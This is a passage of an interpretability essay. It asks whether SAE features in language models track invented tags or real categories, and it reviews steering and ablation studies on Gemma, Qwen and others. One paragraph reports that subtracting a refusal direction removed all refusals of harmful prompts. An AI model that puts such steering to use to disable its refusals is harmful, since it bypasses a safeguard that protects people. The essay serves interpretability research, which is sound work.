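The gap persisted at layers 9, 12, 16 and 20. Alignment was 0.91 to 1.18 times the chance level for the number features and 4.8 to 6.8 times for the concept-related ones. Rebuilding the steering direction from only its 8, 32 or 128 largest SAE components gave slopes of 0.88, 2.08 and 1.09 for the effect on neuroticism, compared with 1.27 for the full direction. A few features can therefore produce the effect, although its size doesn't rise or fall steadily with the number of features.

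A second experiment, on formality in Gemma 2 2B, gave similar alignments (0.93 and 7.37 times chance), again with no number features among the top 32 components. But in the steering tests, one condition failed outright and the measured effect was small, so the author claims to have replicated only the geometry.

The results for refusal were different. Subtracting a refusal direction cut the model's refusals of harmful prompts from 100% to 0%, and adding it raised refusals of harmless prompts from 0% to 90%. Of the direction's top 32 components, 13 were also among the features that detected harmful prompts. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors*, an online post on another set of SAEs, describes a similar overlap and presents it as evidence that features that detect and features that control aren't always separate. However, harmful prompts contain no invented marker. A feature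 that detects harmful content is more like a feature for anxious text than like one that detects a number, so the refusal case doesn't show that marker detectors ever control behaviour.

### Whether the model used the tag

Part of the contrast in the table comes from how the author built the steering direction, which is the average difference between high-trait and low-trait prompts. The concept-related features were the ones that differed most between prompts of that kind, so they were almost certain to overlap with the direction to some extent. Digit features probably differed little between the same prompts, which would leave their overlap near chance. The failure to steer with the number features is better evidence, but the post gives no figures for it.

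A test meant to rule out an effect of position has a larger problem. The author generated 90 replies, using ten neuroticism scores, three prompts and three samples of each combination, and measured both groups of features in the replies themselves. The number features stayed near chance, but the correlation between the supplied score and the neuroticism of the replies was −0.015. If the replies were independent, the 95% interval would run from about −0.22 to 0.19, so the score probably explained less than 5% of the variation.

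If the number hardly affected the replies, the features that read it had hardly any effect to carry. One can make this exact by asking what share of the tag's effect passes through the features:

$$M = \frac{y(\text{low tag, features set to high}) - y(\text{low tag})}{y(\text{high tag}) - y(\text{low tag})}$$

In the running example, suppose the log-odds of "the writer wasn't there" are −2 after "[W]" and +2 after "[R]". If setting a feature to its "[R]" value in the "[W]" sentence raises the log-odds to −1, then $M = 1/4$, and the feature accounts for a quarter of the effect. For the neuroticism tag, the denominator is close to zero, so the ratio is meaningless.

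The author considers the possibility that the model represented the score but failed to turn it into behaviour. According to the post, some traits responded clearly to their scores, so repeating the analysis on one of those would be a fairer test. The case comes from one author and one tag format, and moderators on one forum rejected the post as probably of insufficient quality. The case makes a plausible hypothesis more concrete, but it can't show that a model reads a marker and uses it through other features, because this model seems to have barely used the marker.

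### Features that correlate and do nothing

*Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) provides better-controlled evidence that a feature can follow its category closely and have no visible effect. Menon, Krueger and colleagues trained small two-layer language models on artificial languages until over 99% of the strings the models produced were valid, then trained SAEs on the output of the first layer.

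One of the languages consists of arithmetic expressions with the operator written first, as in "plus 3 5". Checking that a string is valid requires counting the expressions still missing. The count starts at 1. An operator that takes $n$ operands raises it by $n-1$, and a digit lowers it by 1, so after "plus 3" the count is 1. One SAE feature tracked whether the count was 1, with a correlation of 0.972. In a second language, a simplified English, other features correlated with adjectives (0.985) and adverbs (0.999).

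Menon and colleagues then clamped these features, holding them at a fixed value during generation. If the model relied on the counting feature, a high value should make it stop after one more expression. In the four published examples, the model wrote exactly as many expressions as the string required (one, two, four or eight) at every setting. Clamping the adjective feature left the mix of parts of speech and the share of grammatical sentences almost unchanged.

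The count depends on the whole string so far, so the counting feature isn't a token detector. A failed intervention is therefore poor evidence that a feature is a token artifact. The model may have the same information in other features. These are also tiny models of artificial languages, and Menon and colleagues caution that natural language could complicate things further.

They propose adding a term to the SAE's training loss that rewards features with predictable effects. It takes the codes $l_1$ and $l_2$ of two similar tokens from one sequence and penalises the SAE unless mixing the codes also mixes the model's outputs:

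$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{caus}} = \big\lVert g(\lambda l_1 + (1-\lambda)l_2) - \lambda g(l_1) - (1-\lambda)g(l_2)\big\rVert^2$$

The function $g$ turns a code into the model's scores for the next token, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With this term, clamping the adjective feature did shift the parts of speech as predicted, although sentences quickly became ungrammatical. The method found features only for adjectives, verbs and adverbs. In this grammar, what can follow one of these words doesn't depend on the earlier context. A preference for such features could be unhelpful in tagged text, where a new sentence usually follows "[R]" whatever came before. The extra term might then favour a detector for the tag over a feature for reported events.

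In much larger models too, a probe can predict a trait accurately without giving a direction that steers it. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) describes linear probes trained on the SAE features of Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters. Each probe predicted whether a prompt called for a high or low level of some trait, and Yap converted its weights into a steering direction. The probes for tool use and for attitude to risk used the same SAE and were almost equally accurate, with $R^2$ values of 0.792 and 0.795. In 50 test scenarios, the tool-use direction moderately increased the number of tool calls ($d = 0.39$). The risk direction didn't increase it, and 70% of the scenarios had no tool calls, compared with 38% without steering. Counting tool calls favours the tool-use direction, but the risk direction seems only to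 have suppressed behaviour.

Yap also found that the effect of steering depends on when the direction is added. A direction for autonomy had a large effect when added throughout ($d = 1.01$), a smaller one when added only while the model read the prompt (0.61), and none when added only while it wrote the answer (0.02). The model unusually combines recurrent and attention layers, so other models may respond differently. Still, researchers studying a tag in a prompt should steer while the model reads that prompt, or they could miss a real effect.

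Steering a feature can also have a different effect from the one its accuracy suggests. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino studied a feature that separated known from unknown entities with an AUC of 0.814. Steering it induced hallucinations and did not improve the model's calibration.

### Input features and output features

One reason for such mismatches is that some features mainly reflect what the model has read, while others mainly affect what it writes. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give each feature a score for each role. They multiply the feature's decoder direction by the model's output matrix to find the 20 tokens it promotes most. The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that are also on this list. For the output score, they greatly amplify the feature after the neutral prompt "In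 my experience," and measure how much more probable the best-ranked token on the list becomes.

Among 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, those in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores close to zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in between. Few features scored high on both.

One input feature from layer 8 fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82. Amplifying it moderately had no clear effect, but amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". By contrast, amplifying an output feature from layer 22 produced coherent sentences about hair.

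In the "primary" example, the feature had the same effect on the model as reading the token. Amplifying a detector for an invented marker such as "[R]" might likewise make the model act as if it had just read "[R]". If the model has learned what the tag means, it would then treat "The bridge fell" as a report. A category feature would be expected to produce the same result, even though this feature detected only the tag.

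Choosing features by output score improves steering. On the external benchmark AxBench, ignoring features with an output score below 0.1 raised the SAE's result at layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B from 0.293 to 0.546, about half the 1.075 that prompting achieved. At layer 31, the gain was smaller, from 0.387 to 0.470. But this filter is unsuitable for finding out whether a model uses a marker, because the score measures whether a feature makes the model write certain tokens, and reading "[R]" need not make it write "[R]". A high score would more likely identify a feature that produces the tag, which is different from a feature that represents reported events.

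### Removing single-token features

Amplifying a feature can push a model far outside its normal range, while ablating it removes only what was there. Using ablation, Cho and colleagues found that single-token features usually help the model predict their own token, and that the effect depends on the layer.

For the GemmaScope SAEs of Gemma-2-2B, removing such a feature lowered its token's score by an average of 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter. If the scores of all other tokens stay the same, these drops reduce the token's odds by about 2% and 23%. Early ablations disrupted later layers more than late ones did, causing 4 to 16 times as much total disruption across the four sets of SAEs compared. An early feature for "[R]" could therefore substantially affect later processing while barely changing the prediction of "[R]" itself.

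The kind of token also matters. Features for numbers and digits had the largest effects, with an average drop of 0.522, compared with 0.063 for ordinary nouns, so number features in general probably have some effect. The ones in the personality experiment may well have helped Gemma predict numbers, but steering for neuroticism would not show that.

The SAE families also differ in later layers, where LlamaScope features again seem the most replaceable. Removing single-token features detectably affected at least one later layer for 92% to 100% of the starting layers in the GemmaScope and BatchTopK SAEs, but for only 31% to 34% in LlamaScope. Changing only the activation function didn't account for the differences between families, so Cho and colleagues suspect other aspects of training. If a researcher ablates one feature for an invented tag and sees no change, the result may reflect the SAE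 more than the model. Jointly ablating all the features that fire at the tag, and repeating the test with a second SAE, would make a negative result more convincing.

For a claim about a category, the outcome to measure after an ablation is whether the model still represents the writer as reporting the event second-hand, not the score of the tag's own token.

### Amplifying the markers of a conversation

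Developers train chat models with invented markers on a very large scale. They insert special tokens to show where each message begins and ends, and the words "user" and "assistant" to identify the speaker. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Block*, steered features that respond to these markers. They used SAEs trained with FAST, which processes each conversation separately instead of joining texts and cutting them into equal-length blocks.

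The researchers used 1,000 prompts to find the features most active on the markers, then amplified those features while the model answered ten other questions. The paper describes results for three of the ten. Moderate amplification made the answers more detailed and polite, while strong amplification led to repetition, invented facts or a sudden change of language. The useful range of amplification was fairly wide for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but narrow for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

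When asked in Chinese for the main difference between a hammer and a magnet, Qwen normally gave one short paragraph. With the feature amplified, it described each object in turn, listed the differences in numbered points and ended with a summary. The content was much the same. No one rated the answers blind or compared the effect with that of a random direction of the same length, so it isn't clear that the improvement is real or specific to these features.

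Li and colleagues go well beyond the evidence when they suggest that the features encode "meta-cognitive" aspects of the model's reasoning. A marker that opens a message normally comes before a helpful answer, so strengthening its signal could exaggerate the style of such answers without involving reasoning.

It isn't clear what the Qwen feature detects. Its average peak activation was 39.9 on the marker that opens a message, 37.2 on "user" and only 3.7 on "assistant". The feature may represent the user's turn, but it may also reflect position, since language models often have unusually large activations at the start of a text. One could test the first idea by amplifying the feature and checking whether the model then attributes a message to the user when nothing else identifies the speaker.

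### Matching the effect to the category

A causal effect alone can't distinguish a token detector from a category feature, because both can be useful to a model. The higher benchmark scores from steering reasoning features therefore don't show which kind those features are. The test is whether the effect follows the category. The next table compares the predictions for a model that has learned what "[R]" means, assuming that no other feature takes over after an ablation. The first four rows concern the model's answer when asked whether the writer was there.

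| Intervention | Detector for "[R]" | Category feature |
|---|---|---|
| Steering on "The bridge fell" | shifts towards "no" | shifts towards "no" |
| Ablation on "The bridge fell [R]" | less likely to be "no" | less likely to be "no" |
| Ablation on "According to the radio, the bridge fell" | no change | less likely to be "no" |
| Ablation on "◆ The bridge fell", in a held-out notation | no change | less likely to be "no" |
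| Ablation on "Press the key labelled [R]" | may forget which key to press | no change |

A researcher would probably start with the experiments in the first two rows, but they can't distinguish a tag detector from a category feature. Ablation on untagged text can, because the tag detector is inactive there and ablating it changes nothing. Ablating a category feature may also leave the answer unchanged if the model can answer from the word "radio" alone, so a change in the answer is more informative than no change.

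Steering a feature should also have a specific effect. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) examined concepts such as sentiment, subject area and tense. Each SAE feature's activity corresponded to at most one concept, but steering the feature usually affected many, even when the training text contained the concepts in balanced combinations. Yap's five directions supposedly had different meanings, such as persistence and deference, but all mainly changed whether the model acted on its own or asked the user. A feature for reported events should change what the model treats as the source of the information and leave the sentence's tense, sentiment and topic alone. Steering with random directions of the same length, and with features equally active on other subjects, shows how much change to expect from any disturbance.

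One can also start with a direction that changes behaviour and look for its SAE features, as recommended in the personality experiment. Results seem to vary. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla compared steering directions for 950 concepts with the SAE features for the same concepts in Gemma-2-2B-IT. A concept's feature was among the top 20 components of its steering direction in at most 0.4% of cases. Where directions did seem to align with SAE features, most of those features concerned formatting and syntax.

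For an invented marker, the steering direction should therefore come from untagged paraphrases, like the training data for the classifiers suggested earlier, because otherwise its largest components could well be tag detectors. The outcome should also be measured without tags. If steering only makes the model write "[R]" more often, it has affected the marker rather than the category. An effect on the category would also appear in ordinary English, for instance as more sentences with "apparently" and fewer with "I saw".
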